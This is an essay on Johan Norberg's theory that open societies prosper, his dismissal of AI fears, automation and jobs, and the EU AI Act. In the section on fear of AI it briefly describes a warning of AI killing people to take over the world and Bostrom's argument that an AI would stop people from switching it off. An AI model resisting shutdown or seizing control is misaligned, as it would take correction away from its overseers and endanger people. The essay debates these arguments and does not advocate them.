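# Johan Norberg on fear of AI and regulation in advance

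## Norberg's work and theory of progress

Johan Norberg (born 1973) is a Swedish historian of ideas. He argues that societies prosper while they stay open to new ideas, foreign goods and strangers, and decline when fear leads them to close. He has a master's degree from the University of Stockholm, according to the Fraser Institute's *Johan Norberg*. Since 2007 he has been a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, and since 2017 he has also been an executive editor at Free To Choose Media, which makes documentaries for American public television. The Cato Institute's *Johan Norberg* lists films on energy, India and Adam Smith, more than 20 books, and a video series on innovation. Another series, made up of 172 videos a minute or two long, drew around 10 million views in total, according to Free To Choose Media's *Dead Wrong with Johan Norberg*.

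Norberg advocates free markets, most openly in *The Capitalist Manifesto* (2023), and uses history to support his case. He develops his theory of progress in three other books. *Progress* (2016) describes how far life has improved, *Open* (2020) explains why, and *Peak Human* (2025) applies the explanation to seven past and present civilisations. His position is a form of techno-optimism, the view that new technology has mostly improved human life and can be expected to keep doing so, but he adds that the improvement can stop. In *Johan Norberg’s History of the World in 7 Golden Ages* (2025), a reviewer for Advisor Perspectives who had also reviewed two of his earlier books found that the usually cheerful Norberg now sees warning signs.

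### The record

*Progress* consists mostly of measurements. Bailey, in *There's Never Been A Better Time to Be Alive*, reports that global life expectancy rose from 31 years in 1900 to more than 71 by the time *Progress* came out. The share of people in extreme poverty fell from about 94 percent in 1800 to 37 percent in 1990 and less than 10 percent by about 2015. Henderson, in *What a Wonderful World*, cites the book's figures on child mortality and literacy. In 1960, 232 of every 1,000 children born in low- and middle-income countries died before the age of five, compared with 47 in the most recent data Norberg had. Worldwide literacy rose from 21 percent in 1900 to 86 percent in 2015.

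These numbers are now a decade old. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Best books of 2025* gives a newer poverty figure of roughly 8 percent. If both poverty figures use the same definition, nearly all of the fall since 1990 had already happened when Norberg published. The long trend is hard to dispute, but its present speed is less certain.

Norberg gives much of the credit for better diets to synthetic fertiliser and farm machinery, and then to the agronomist Norman Borlaug, who bred a high-yield wheat in Mexico. Borlaug tried to send 35 truckloads of the seed to India and Pakistan through Los Angeles. As Henderson retells it, the Mexican police and the American government tried to block the shipment because the United States banned seed imports. Borlaug persisted, and by Norberg's account the two countries came to grow about seven times as much wheat as in 1965. The story is typical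 of Norberg in that an official rule obstructs an outsider with an untested product.

Norberg also thinks it is dangerous that so few people know the record of progress. Bailey cites a poll in which only 6 percent of Americans said the world was getting better. Norberg warns that people who believe everything is falling apart stop supporting the free institutions that produced the gains. *Open* sets out to show that those institutions did produce them, which a table of improvements cannot establish.

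### Why people open up, and why they close

Norberg uses "openness" to mean a society's readiness to admit foreign goods, people, ideas and untested methods, judged by the standards of its own time. Mazik (2022), in *What Made Humanity’s success?*, reports the strong form of his claim, that openness was the reason every time wealth, innovation and living standards have risen.

Norberg's theory of progress begins with cooperation. In a talk on the book, he pointed to the whites of human eyes, which let others see where a person is looking. Apes have darker eyes, which make it harder for rivals to notice what they have found. Humans gained more by showing each other where prey or predators were and acting together. Trade and migration extend this advantage to strangers, since each person can use what others know. When more people try and combine methods, more attempts fail, but there are also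 more of the rare successes that others can copy.

The same evolution left a second instinct, to watch for outsiders and cheats, because bands that cooperated well were dangerous to their neighbours. Norberg's evidence is an experiment in which researchers sorted students by whether they preferred a painting by Klee or by Kandinsky and then had them divide rewards among strangers. The students favoured their own group and would even accept less for it if the other group lost more. Norberg adds that human instincts formed before the period in which most groups could grow richer together, which would be only the last minute if the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens* were one day.

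*How Civilizations Lose Their Spark—and How We Might Keep Ours* (Reason, 2025), an extract from Norberg's *Peak Human*, describes people as both "traders" and "tribalists". In his account, threats bring out the tribalist instinct, and whole societies can have a fight-or-flight reaction. During war, plague or recession, people look for scapegoats and retreat behind walls. The walls keep out ideas and goods that might have helped with the original danger, so the danger grows and the fear seems justified.

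Psychological studies of students dividing small rewards cannot alone explain why an empire would close its ports. Tom Palmer, who commented on Norberg's talk and called the book "awesome", still thought it had neglected the medieval church's independence from kings, which split power in Europe and let people move between jurisdictions. Palmer also raised the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that marriage outside the clan helped to create prosperity, whereas Norberg treats the modern family as a result of prosperity. On either account, openness grew out of institutions that a society cannot build quickly.

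### Seven golden ages

*Peak Human* tests the theory against seven golden ages, which Norberg defines as periods when culture, science, technology and the economy all flourish together. They are classical Athens, the Roman Republic and early Empire, the Abbasid Caliphate centred on Baghdad, Song China, Renaissance Italy, the Dutch Republic, and the Anglosphere from the Industrial Revolution to the present. These societies differed widely in religion and geography. According to Norberg (2025), in *Why Civilizations Flourish—and Fail*, they all habitually borrowed from others and had some check on people who wanted to stop change.

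Such people exist everywhere. Elites owe their position to particular ideas and ways of producing things, so innovation threatens them. Norberg asks why they succeed in stopping it at some moments and fail at others, and argues that they succeed when fear brings the rest of society over to their side. Two of the declines illustrate how he thinks this happens.

*The Real Threats to Golden Ages Come From Within* (Vasquez, 2025) quotes the book's claim that Song China (960–1279) came closer to an industrial revolution than any other classic civilisation. Between 60 and 70 percent of farmers owned land. The capital, Kaifeng, reached 1.3 million people when Paris had about 50,000. In an interview with the website Human Progress, Norberg described how officials had kept townspeople in separate walled quarters after dark, until traders and neighbours broke the system down and the authorities gave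 way. The Song Chinese used paper money, made more iron and steel than Europe would for centuries, and experimented with water power for textile machines.

Norberg dates China's closure to the Ming dynasty, which took power in 1368, after the Mongols had conquered the Song. He does not blame closure for the conquest. In The Atlas Society's *Objectively Speaking with Johan Norberg Transcript* (2025), he said that "good historians can disagree" about its causes and that the war took almost half a century. The Ming promised stability after a long period of chaos. In Norberg's account, its rulers destroyed some of the mechanical engineering, imposed the death penalty for foreign trade, let the ocean-going fleet rot in harbour and burned the maps. They also bound people to their villages and occupations, and made them dress in the style of 400 years earlier. China became stable, he says, but then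 stagnated for centuries, which left it too weak to resist the colonial powers.

When a Ming emperor gave up exploration in 1433, nobody could appeal, because one court could decide for everybody. The Conservative's article *Peak Human* (2026) highlights the comparison with Columbus in Norberg's book. The kings of Portugal, France and England turned Columbus down before he found a sponsor in Spain.

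The dates fit Norberg's account less well than he suggests. The Ming themselves launched the great voyages, which ended in 1433, 65 years into the dynasty, so the turn inward looks slower than a frightened reaction to chaos would be. In a review quoted by Econlib (2025), The Economist blames "reactionary Ming policies" for a halving of Chinese incomes between 1080 and 1400. But the Ming ruled for only the last 32 of those 320 years, and the Song ruled for the first 199. Norberg's case is stronger for the long stagnation that followed than for the fall in incomes.

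The Dutch decline was much faster. The Republic had little land and no state church, and it took in Jews from Iberia, Protestants from France, and philosophers whose books other countries burned. Its merchants could raise money on a stock exchange while their English rivals still had to fund each voyage separately. Norberg calls the Republic the richest civilisation in history up to that time. In 1672 England and France attacked it together. A desperate population handed power to William of Orange, the stadtholder, who was the Republic's princely chief officer. A mob lynched Johan de Witt, the statesman who had done most for the golden age, and ate parts of his body. Calvinist hard-liners then purged the universities of Enlightenment thinkers.

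The threat to the Dutch in 1672 was real. Norberg sometimes argues that people exaggerate threats and sometimes that closing a society is a mistake even when the threat is real. The Dutch case supports only the second argument, and only imperfectly, because in his account William, the strongman of the Dutch decline, also helped start the next golden age by bringing Dutch ideas about property, trade and free speech to England when he invaded in 1688. The Conservative's reviewer doubts that link and traces the English revolution of that year to older Germanic ideas of consent and rebellion.

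### Athenians and Spartans

Norberg borrows the names for the two responses to danger from Thucydides, the Greek historian of the war between Athens and Sparta. The Athenian mindset is to go out into the world to learn and acquire something new, while the Spartan mindset is to stay at home and protect what one has. Norberg thinks the Spartan mindset defeats itself, because people have to keep producing knowledge and wealth and can't preserve them just by guarding them. In *Decline and fall*, an interview with New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, he said that the world had moved rapidly towards the Spartan mindset over the past 10 to 15 years.

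Sparta is also the closest the book comes to a comparison case. It left no philosophy or literature, and Norberg argues that even its soldiers were overrated, since they trained hard but never mastered sieges, supply or naval war. He explains Sparta's victory over Athens by arguing that the long war had already turned the Athenians to hunting traitors. He treats the execution of Socrates as the model for a moment that every golden age reaches, when a society punishes the free thinkers it used to be proud of. Still, Athens' defeat by a closed neighbour fits poorly with the claim that openness makes societies secure.

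Norberg's practical advice, given to Human Progress, is to learn to "count to 10" when anxious. Applied to policy, it would fit poorly with precautionary regulation, which restricts a technology before anyone has shown harm, often by requiring its makers to prove it safe. Norberg wants people to delay the restriction while the experiments go on, though a defender of precautionary rules might reply that those rules are also a way of waiting.

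### Is the pattern too neat?

The economist Paul Seabright enjoyed *Peak Human* but distrusted its tidiness in his review, *Messy versus Tidy* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026). He compared it to a book that explains a champion football team's success by saying the team found a great way to score goals. He accepts that the successful societies were open to innovation, but asks what made them open, since no one can simply decide on openness. He also asks why the golden age lasted less than a century in Athens and Holland but more than two centuries in Rome, Song China and the United States.

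The way Norberg chose his cases makes the problem worse. He told Human Progress that he consulted scholars, drew up a long list of places that had made tremendous progress, and kept the most impressive. Such a sample can show what the successes had in common, but it provides little evidence of how many open societies failed.

Before Seabright's review appeared, Norberg had taken the opposite view of choice, telling The Atlas Society that golden ages are "not a fate" and that people choose them. Yet his accounts of how they began support Seabright's view more than his. The Athenians took to the sea because their soil was poor, and the Song state encouraged commerce because it needed revenue to pay its soldiers. Choice fits the endings better, since a court can ban ships by decree but can't make a population inventive that way. Norberg's theory also implies that how long a golden age lasts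 depends a good deal on when a war or plague arrives, which is close to the "brute luck" that Seabright offers as one possibility.

The other standing objection is that all seven societies practised slavery. Smith (2025), in *Have we reached peak humanity?*, reports Norberg's answer that unsuccessful societies had slaves too. That is a fair reason to deny that slavery explains why some societies succeeded and others did not, but it does not show how much of the seven societies' wealth depended on slavery.

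Norberg sees one large difference between the present golden age and earlier ones. When Rome or Baghdad fell, knowledge disappeared with it, sometimes for a thousand years. Today there are roughly fifty prosperous, open societies, according to a count from *Peak Human* quoted by Advisor Perspectives, and if some closed themselves off, others could carry on. This protects against the kind of decline the book describes, but much less against an existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, because no other society would be left to take over. Norberg allowed for this exception when he told Human Progress that civilisation would not end completely this time "unless we do something really bad".

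## Norberg's case that fear of AI repeats earlier scares

In 2018 Norberg did not count AI among the things bad enough to end civilisation. In *Dead Wrong*, a series of very short videos, Norberg (2018) responded to a warning by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, that AI is "more dangerous than nukes". In the video's version of the warning, super robots will see people as rivals, kill them in self-defence and take over the world. Norberg answers that this is dead wrong. Human Progress posted the video on 14 November 2018, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Free To Choose Media, which called it "Will the Robots Kill Us?", adds in its summary that science fiction fans "will have to keep on imagining". The summary gives no reasons for this verdict, so they have to come from Norberg's other work on technology scares, the waves of public alarm about new technologies that he thinks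 mostly proved false or exaggerated.

In August 2014 Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Gizmodo's *AI More Dangerous Than Nukes*. The video's summary drops "potentially". Newcomb (2014) kept the hedge in the headline, *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, but opened by saying that Musk feared AI more than nuclear war. The missing word matters because a person who calls something potentially dangerous is asking for caution. Norberg would need to answer that by showing that the chance of harm is too small to justify caution, which is harder than showing that killer robots are unlikely.

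The part about self-defence is closer to Bostrom's argument that an AI pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it didn't resent them or think of them as rivals. Musk's conduct also gives sceptics some grounds for doubt. He invested in OpenAI and later competed with it, and Gizmodo sees "a strange kind of cognitive dissonance" in warning about a technology while building it.

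The series' format also did not suit probabilities. It ran weekly for four years from 2015, according to Hawkins (2021), in *Johan Norberg’s New & Improved Web Series Debuts November 17*, and a typical episode stated a popular belief and then declared it dead wrong. Besides killer robots, episodes covered debt relief, outsourcing, fears about drones and automation taking jobs, and the idea that people online hear only opinions they already hold (in Free To Choose Media's summary, "we are stuck in our internet bubbles"). In a minute or two of video titled "Dead Wrong", Norberg could call a fear false but had little room to call it improbable. The 2018 verdict may therefore sound more certain than a longer treatment would have.

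### Bicycles, forks, plastics and computers

Norberg's next web series, *New and Improved*, began in November 2021 and drew on *Open*. Its premise, as Miss Liberty quotes it, is that people once considered world-changing innovations "bizarre, ridiculous, even…scandalous". The four episodes closest to the argument about AI support different parts of it.

The bicycle is the best example of a plain scare. In *New and Improved*, Norberg (2022) recalls that people in the nineteenth century thought cycling would make women infertile and leave riders deformed. It did neither. The journalist Jason Feifer adds background that strengthens Norberg's case. In Reason's *Pessimists Archive Podcaster Jason Feifer Debunks Past Panics*, he describes doctors who thought a woman had a fixed stock of energy and that novels drained it. People believed that reading novels could make women insane and infertile.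 In his podcast episode on the bicycle, which Human Progress published, Feifer also tells of insane patients who were sent on long rides to ease their minds.

When critics blame both a book and a machine for infertility, the charge probably has little to do with either. Feifer wonders whether people believed in the medical danger or disliked the idea of women gaining access to more of the world. If they disliked the idea, they were wrong about the medicine but right about the social change, since bicycles did let women travel more freely. Their more interesting error would then be dreading a change that most people now welcome. Norberg's theory that people cling to familiar arrangements when they feel threatened explains that error rather well.

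Norberg says that critics condemned the fork as "unmanly and satanic", and that centuries later it was so popular that an American president limited its use. The story shows that people can be hostile to a harmless object because it is new. But the critics were hardly making a prediction, so the story is less useful for judging how often people are wrong when they expect a physical danger.

Plastics fit Norberg's argument less well. The episode summary in Free To Choose Network's *Johan Norberg's New and Improved* credits plastics with making modern health care, travel and technology possible, and notes that many people condemn them. The argument over plastic waste continues, so concern about plastics can't yet be called a false alarm. They are a better example of people overlooking benefits that have become ordinary.

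People doubted the personal computer rather than feared it. According to Free To Choose Network's video *Johan Norberg's New and Improved* (2021), both Soviets and Americans once considered it an economic dead end, and the world's elite thought it a worthless novelty. A decentralised market let a few enthusiasts prove them wrong. For Norberg, this is a reason to distrust anyone who wants to judge a technology before people have tried it. But the elite underestimated a machine, whereas people who fear extinction from AI think machines will become extremely capable. The example could equally be used against the video, which treats super robots as science fiction and so may also underestimate what machines will be able to do.

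These four are among the 38 episodes Free To Choose Network lists, on subjects as varied as concrete, coffee and John Locke. Only the summaries for the bicycle, the fork and plastics mention people fearing or condemning a technology. Norberg chose the subjects because they changed the world for the better. He includes the scares as good stories about successful things, and does not set out to count how many alarms proved right.

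### From old scares to AI

Norberg has not set out his argument about AI step by step, but readers can piece it together from what he has written and said. It starts with the fight-or-flight reaction that he attributes to whole societies. In *My chat (+transcript) with Johan Norberg on the case for capitalism*, a conversation with the economics writer James Pethokoukis about *The Capitalist Manifesto*, he traced the present mood to the financial crisis, wars and the pandemic, none of which has anything to do with AI. If Norberg is right, how much alarm a new technology causes depends partly on how frightened people already were when it arrived, so strong alarm is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

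The old scares are supposed to show that such alarms are also common and usually mistaken. A calculation with invented numbers, which is not Norberg's, shows why that would matter. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new technologies are seriously dangerous and that people always raise the alarm about those five. If they also raise it about 80 of the 95 harmless ones, only 5 of the 85 alarms are right. A technology that people raise the alarm about then has about a 6 percent chance of being dangerous, barely more than the 5 percent chance for any new technology. If people raised the alarm about only 10 of the harmless ones, a third of the alarms would be right, and an alarm would deserve a great deal of attention.

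By this reasoning, the fact that many people fear AI should count for little. But this does not address their particular arguments. Earlier scares about things like forks do not show whether Bostrom's claim about machines that resist being switched off is sound.

Norberg thinks people keep making the same mistake because they can picture a loss more easily than a gain. A danger is usually one definite thing, while gains come from large numbers of people trying things that nobody planned, so nobody can describe the gains beforehand. The example he gave Pethokoukis was the pandemic, when entrepreneurs found new suppliers and innovators came up with a vaccine in, by his estimate, about three months. Even afterwards people overlook the gains, and many remember the previous 20 years mainly for the crises. Norberg himself described those years as rough, yet more than 130,000 people a day had escaped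 extreme poverty, and four million fewer children died in the latest year than in 2002.

Being afraid of the wrong thing also does harm. Talking to Reason about *Progress*, Norberg warned that "fear will become a self-fulfilling prophecy". He was speaking about nationalism and populism, but the warning would apply equally to a society that held back its innovators out of fear of AI. Someone who accepts Norberg's case will give less weight to alarm about AI and will also think that a false alarm does real damage. The case is weakest on how much less weight to give, since Norberg has never put a figure on it. The 2018 video in effect gives the fear no weight, which the examples can't justify, because even a list made up entirely of false alarms would only make the next alarm unlikely to be right.

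One of Norberg's remarks about finance could, however, support a concern about AI. He told Pethokoukis that regulators before the financial crisis had tried to make capitalism safe by steering everybody towards the same top-rated securities. When everyone behaves alike, he said, one failure becomes a massive disaster, and decentralisation is partly a protection against that. He was criticising regulators and not discussing AI, but his reasoning could count against AI safety rules that force all developers into a single method. It would also be a reason to worry if most of the economy came to depend on a handful of similar models, whoever had chosen them, and that worry doesn't depend on science fiction.

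### What he has said since ChatGPT

Norberg discussed AI as an opportunity in the Pethokoukis interview, and killer robots did not come up. He named AI, along with mRNA technology and the new space race, as one of the frontiers of the economy where capital and labour ought to go. He thought years of low interest rates had kept too many old businesses alive, and he complained that attitudes and rules now discourage people from trying "new weird stuff".

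He also used AI as evidence for openness. People had expected China to lead, he said, but America was ahead partly because it learned from others. More than half of its top AI experts had a background or education in another country, and almost a third came from China. He also cited Chinese censorship, because developers there have to teach their machines "what not to say" as well as what to say. American companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so the contrast is less sharp than he suggests, though his objection is to a government deciding on the refusals. His point about immigration is stronger and follows directly from the theory in *Open*.

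In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which the Swedish-born physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Olsson (2023), in *Why the Swedes are losing the AI debate*, counts 33,002 signatories, including Musk, and explains that the pause would have let developers assess their effect on society without the stress of competitors getting ahead. Norberg appears to have said nothing in public about the letter or Tegmark, in Swedish or English, and there is no evidence that he signed the counter-letter from Warp News, a Swedish site for optimistic news.

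His general view of competition does suggest where he and Tegmark would disagree. The letter describes rivalry between laboratories as a pressure that stops them from thinking, while Norberg sees rivalry as the way people find things out. "It's okay to fail," he told Pethokoukis, because firms that risk their own money learn from failure and move on, while governments that have picked a winner keep spending. That holds as long as somebody is left to learn from the failure, which people who signed the letter because they feared extinction doubted.

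Norberg's more recent appearances have mostly been about *Peak Human*. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, describes a conversation with him about openness, immigration and retreat from globalisation. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *How to Save Western Civilisation* (2025) says he regards cultural optimism and self-belief as preconditions for a golden age. If he is right, public gloom about AI could do harm even before any parliament passed a law. He discussed AI with Nick Gillespie in May 2026 for Reason's *Why Populism Leads to Decline*. The magazine's introduction says that he "explores the promise of artificial intelligence" and explains why optimism and innovation can still win.

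Schlott (2026) gives the plainest recent version of the historical argument in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a column the Cato Institute published in November. Schlott grants in the title that AI is frightening and responds that technology has made lives better. Norberg would presumably agree with much of the column, but his own statements on AI since ChatGPT have been about who will develop it and whether they will be allowed to.

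The main change since 2018 is that Norberg, who then made fun of AI as a film plot, now uses it as one of his examples of what an open society can produce. His worry about fear predates the robot video and has, if anything, grown. He seems not to have added to or retracted his verdict on Musk regarding extinction. His remark to Human Progress about doing "something really bad" leaves more room for catastrophe than the video did, but it was about civilisation in general.

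## Norberg on automation, jobs and regulation in advance

Well before ChatGPT, Norberg was arguing against the fear that machines would take people's jobs. In a 2018 episode of *Dead Wrong*, he rejected the idea that drones would put pilots out of work and that everybody else would soon follow. Free to Choose Network's *More Robots, More Problems?* (2019) describes another episode, about a report that machines would take over 47 percent of all jobs by 2030. Norberg answered that people had misread the report and overstated the effects of automation.

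Norberg makes the fuller case in *The Capitalist Manifesto*, but there he is writing about factories. None of the nine chapters in the Spanish edition, *El manifiesto capitalista*, is about AI. He spent almost 18 minutes on the question "Will AI Destroy The Labour Market?" in an interview with the podcast *Curious Worldview*, but the show notes list only the segment's title, not his answer. The discussion of AI and work below therefore mostly applies his argument about factories.

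### Where the factory jobs went

Norberg was replying to politicians who blame foreign trade for the loss of industrial work. He concedes that rich countries lose factory jobs as they grow richer. But according to a review by Woronoff (2024), he attributes almost seven times as many of the lost jobs to rising productivity, mainly from automation, as to outsourcing. The United States lost around a third of its manufacturing jobs in 45 years while its industrial output more than doubled, so output per worker at least tripled. Carliner (2024), in *The Capitalist Manifesto*, adds Norberg's observation that factory jobs have been disappearing in Germany and Japan since the 1970s and in China since 2013. The Chinese case supports his argument most, since competition from China can hardly explain job losses there.

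The free-market think tank IEA's *Book review* summarises Norberg as arguing that the processes that make some jobs redundant also make goods cheaper, which leaves consumers richer and creates demand for new jobs elsewhere. To use invented numbers, if automation cuts the price of a washing machine from $600 to $450, the buyer has $150 left for a restaurant meal or a haircut, which somebody has to provide. Economists call this process creative destruction, because new products and methods displace old firms and jobs while creating others. Norberg does not promise that the new jobs will be dream jobs, but he finds no evidence that people like their work less than in earlier decades.

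He also thinks protecting old jobs costs more than it saves. Woronoff cites an analysis in the book which found that, for each job American trade barriers saved, they destroyed enough purchasing power to pay for six more workers. Tariffs on imported washing machines raised their price by 11.5 percent. Norberg would presumably make the same objection to a law that kept people in jobs AI could do, since customers would pay for it without noticing.

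Norberg is probably right that automation eliminated more jobs than foreign competition did, but the exact seven-to-one ratio is unreliable. Econlib quotes a review of the conservative writer Oren Cass, who found that American manufacturing productivity had more or less stagnated. Econlib accepts this for recent years but replies that productivity had grown very fast over 30 years. The job losses are also hard to divide between the two causes, because foreign competition closes the least productive factories and pushes the others to automate, and both effects appear in the statistics as higher productivity.

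The same review distinguishes automation from trade, which matters for AI. A factory that automates stays open and may even hire more people in the area, but when trade closes a factory, the whole town loses customers. The IMF's *Righting Globalization's Wrongs* (2026) reports that after such closures, displaced workers failed to replace their lost earnings, house prices and local tax revenues fell, and people moved away so slowly that migration between regions could take decades to restore a balance. Older and less-educated workers moved least. In the IEA's account, Norberg blames expensive housing and occupational licensing for keeping people from moving to better jobs. Cheaper housing would help, but some older workers might still not move.

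Sweden is a useful test because its government tried to resist the change. Bergh and Wernberg (2025) recount in *AI kommer att ta våra jobb* ("AI will take our jobs") that Sweden was the world's fourth-richest country in 1970, with 2 percent unemployment. Governments then tried to rescue industrial companies and failed. Real wages stagnated from 1975 to 1995, and after the 1990s crisis the share of adults without work reached 23 percent. This supports Norberg's view that rescuing old industries does not work. It also means that the adjustment took 20 years, about half a working life.

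The two most detailed critical reviews of the book barely discuss its argument about automation. Lind (2023), in *Why do you love capitalism?*, calls the book a feeble defence of capitalism and attacks its history of trade and its treatment of low-paid workers. But he also writes that financial crises and supply shocks have always been the cause of mass unemployment, which puts him closer to Norberg on this point. Carliner is friendlier but questions Norberg's explanation for the rise in suicides, overdoses and alcohol deaths among less-educated white Americans. Norberg blames expensive health care and benefits that discourage work. Carliner objects that European countries have more generous benefits and no similar rise in deaths. If generous welfare states reduce the harm of losing a job, that would matter a great deal in a fast transition to AI.

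### If the machine can do the new jobs too

Norberg's argument depends on people using their savings from cheaper goods to buy things that still take human work. Buyers of cheap machine-made cloth spent what they saved on things a loom could not make. But a machine that can do most kinds of thinking could also do much of the work this new spending creates. Prices would then fall further, but people who had lost their wages could not buy even cheap goods unless they owned a share of the machines or received money from the state.

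Slow Boring reports that the AI industry's leading figures expect AI to displace all human workers in the long run, while many economists recall that people have wrongly predicted permanent unemployment from machines for centuries. Ben Jones, an economist interviewed in Kellogg Insight's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, explains why those predictions failed. Automating one part of a job leaves other parts that only people can do, and those parts become more valuable because they are the bottleneck. This is a better argument than the record alone because it gives a mechanism. But every earlier machine did only some tasks, so we can't infer from the record how many bottlenecks a machine with general abilities would leave.

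Jones sees one case in which the pattern would fail, that of mediocre AI rather than superintelligence. Norberg's reasoning may explain why. An AI system only slightly cheaper than the clerk it replaces eliminates the clerk's job but barely lowers prices, so customers have little extra money to spend in ways that would create new jobs.

Employment figures so far slightly favour Norberg. In February 2026, Boston University's *Tech Has Never Caused a Job Apocalypse. Don’t Bet on It Now* cited Greg Ip of the *Wall Street Journal*, who observed that employment in software, supposedly one of the fields most vulnerable to AI, was at a record high. Because this count has no comparison group, it cannot show how many software jobs there would have been without AI. Total employment can also rise while beginners find fewer openings.

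Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for that pattern in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in occupations more and less exposed to AI, allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm. In the first version of the study, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the others. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, reports doubts about such findings, quoting the data analyst John Burn-Murdoch, who saw little evidence of "large-scale AI-driven displacement" among people starting careers in knowledge work. However, total employment can be at a record high while beginners struggle to find work. The new jobs Norberg expects could appear and still not go to the people who lost their chance at an entry-level job.

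### Why Norberg distrusts permission in advance

Norberg's argument about regulation starts from the limits of what anyone can know. In an interview with Walker-Werth and Walker-Werth, *Johan Norberg on Openness, Innovation, and Flourishing* (2022), he granted that caution once made sense, because people who lived close to starvation could die if someone's new crop failed. But he said rich societies can run a hundred experiments and "see ninety-nine fail" if the hundredth is worthwhile.

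Suppose, as a hypothetical, that each of the hundred experiments costs €1 million and the one success is worth €200 million. Running them all leaves society €100 million better off. But an official who examines them one at a time sees a 99 percent chance of failure in each and would have good grounds to refuse it. There is a net gain only if failures stay small, and people who fear catastrophe from AI do not accept that they will.

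Norberg likes a story, which he admits may be apocryphal, about a Roman who invented unbreakable glass and showed it to the emperor. The emperor asked whether anyone else knew the secret. When the man said no, the emperor had him killed, fearing that the glass would make gold less valuable. Norberg asks why the inventor went to the emperor at all when he could have opened a shop. He answers that Rome had no secure property rights or free trade, so an inventor needed the favour of the emperor, who had the most to lose.

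Norberg thinks that modern regulators attract people who have something to lose from inventions. His example is genetically modified food, which needs official authorisation before companies can sell it in the European Union. Because approval is so difficult, he argues, European farmers and food companies have invested in traditional methods. They now have a reason to tell customers that only those methods are safe, and the longer the restriction lasts, the more people depend on it. Nobody lobbies for the crops that companies never developed, because nobody knows what they would have been. In the preface to the English edition of *Capitalist Manifesto*, Norberg (2023) writes that governments offer "a false sense of security" when they restrict trade, migration and construction, and slow the growth that would protect people better.

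Norberg does accept some regulation. Carliner reports that he wants a carbon tax that leaves companies and consumers to work out how to cut emissions. Similarly, he credits artificial fertiliser with saving two billion lives but says people will have to deal with the algae it feeds in lakes and seas. This approach suggests making AI companies pay for the harm they cause, without requiring them to show beforehand that they will cause none. Norberg has not proposed this himself.

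Lind has a good counterexample from workplace safety. Norberg celebrates the fall in American workplace deaths from 20–25 per 100,000 workers in the 1950s and 1960s to about 3.4, citing figures from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Lind points out that this agency is a regulator, founded in 1971 to make workplaces safer. That does not prove the agency caused the fall, but it is awkward for Norberg to credit free markets without saying what the safety rules contributed.

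### The AI Act

Norberg appears to have said nothing in public about the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI. He has criticized other European technology policies, such as those on genetically modified crops and Quaero, a search engine that the French and German governments backed in 2005 to compete with Google. According to Human Progress, he writes in *The Capitalist Manifesto* that Quaero collapsed within a year.

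The Act sets duties for AI systems based on their risk and for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, based on their capabilities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Commission proposed the law in 2021 and that the Council and Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models. In June 2026 the same institutions agreed to amend it through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which the Council approved at the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The dates below come from Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) and *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). The information on the new deepfake restrictions comes from ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

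| Part of the Act | What it demands | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable uses | Nobody may offer or use them | In force; the amendment widens restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material |
| Transparency | Companies must tell people when they are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| General-purpose models | Duties depend on capabilities | The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
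| Standalone high-risk systems, in eight categories | Risk management, data governance and human oversight | Starts on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Similar duties | Starts in August 2028 |

The amendment also simplifies the duties of smaller organisations. It does not change the substance of the high-risk duties, which is why the legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only given itself more time. On Norberg's reasoning the extra time has some value, since companies can go on experimenting, but a company planning a product for 2028 still has to prepare for the same rules.

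His objection to European food law applies only partly to the rules for high-risk AI. Most makers of standalone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, without waiting for an official to approve the product. But they must meet the requirements before anyone has shown that their particular system does harm, so the regulation is still precautionary, though milder.

The best available cost estimate comes from the European Commission, which drafted the law. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports it as €23,850 to €40,400 for each of certain high-risk systems. A company with one such system and €1 million in annual revenue would spend between 2.4 and 4 percent of a year's revenue on it, while the cost would be negligible for a company with €10 billion in revenue. The burden therefore falls more heavily on newcomers, as Norberg would predict, although it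 is hardly enough on its own to keep a well-funded startup out of the market. Companies may worry more about the fines for prohibited practices, which can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Estimates of compliance costs also cannot include products that their inventors gave up on.

Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* tries to show some of that hidden harm. It warns that the Act, together with European privacy law, will make Europe miss the transformation AI is bringing elsewhere, and cites self-driving cars that cut the risk of accidents, deaths and injuries by 91 percent. If Europeans get such cars several years late, people will die in accidents the cars would have prevented, and no regulator will have to answer for those deaths. The article also quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the principal author of the Act's first draft, who blames "alarmism and time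 pressure" for bad laws. His account strongly supports Norberg's theory that frightened societies close themselves off.

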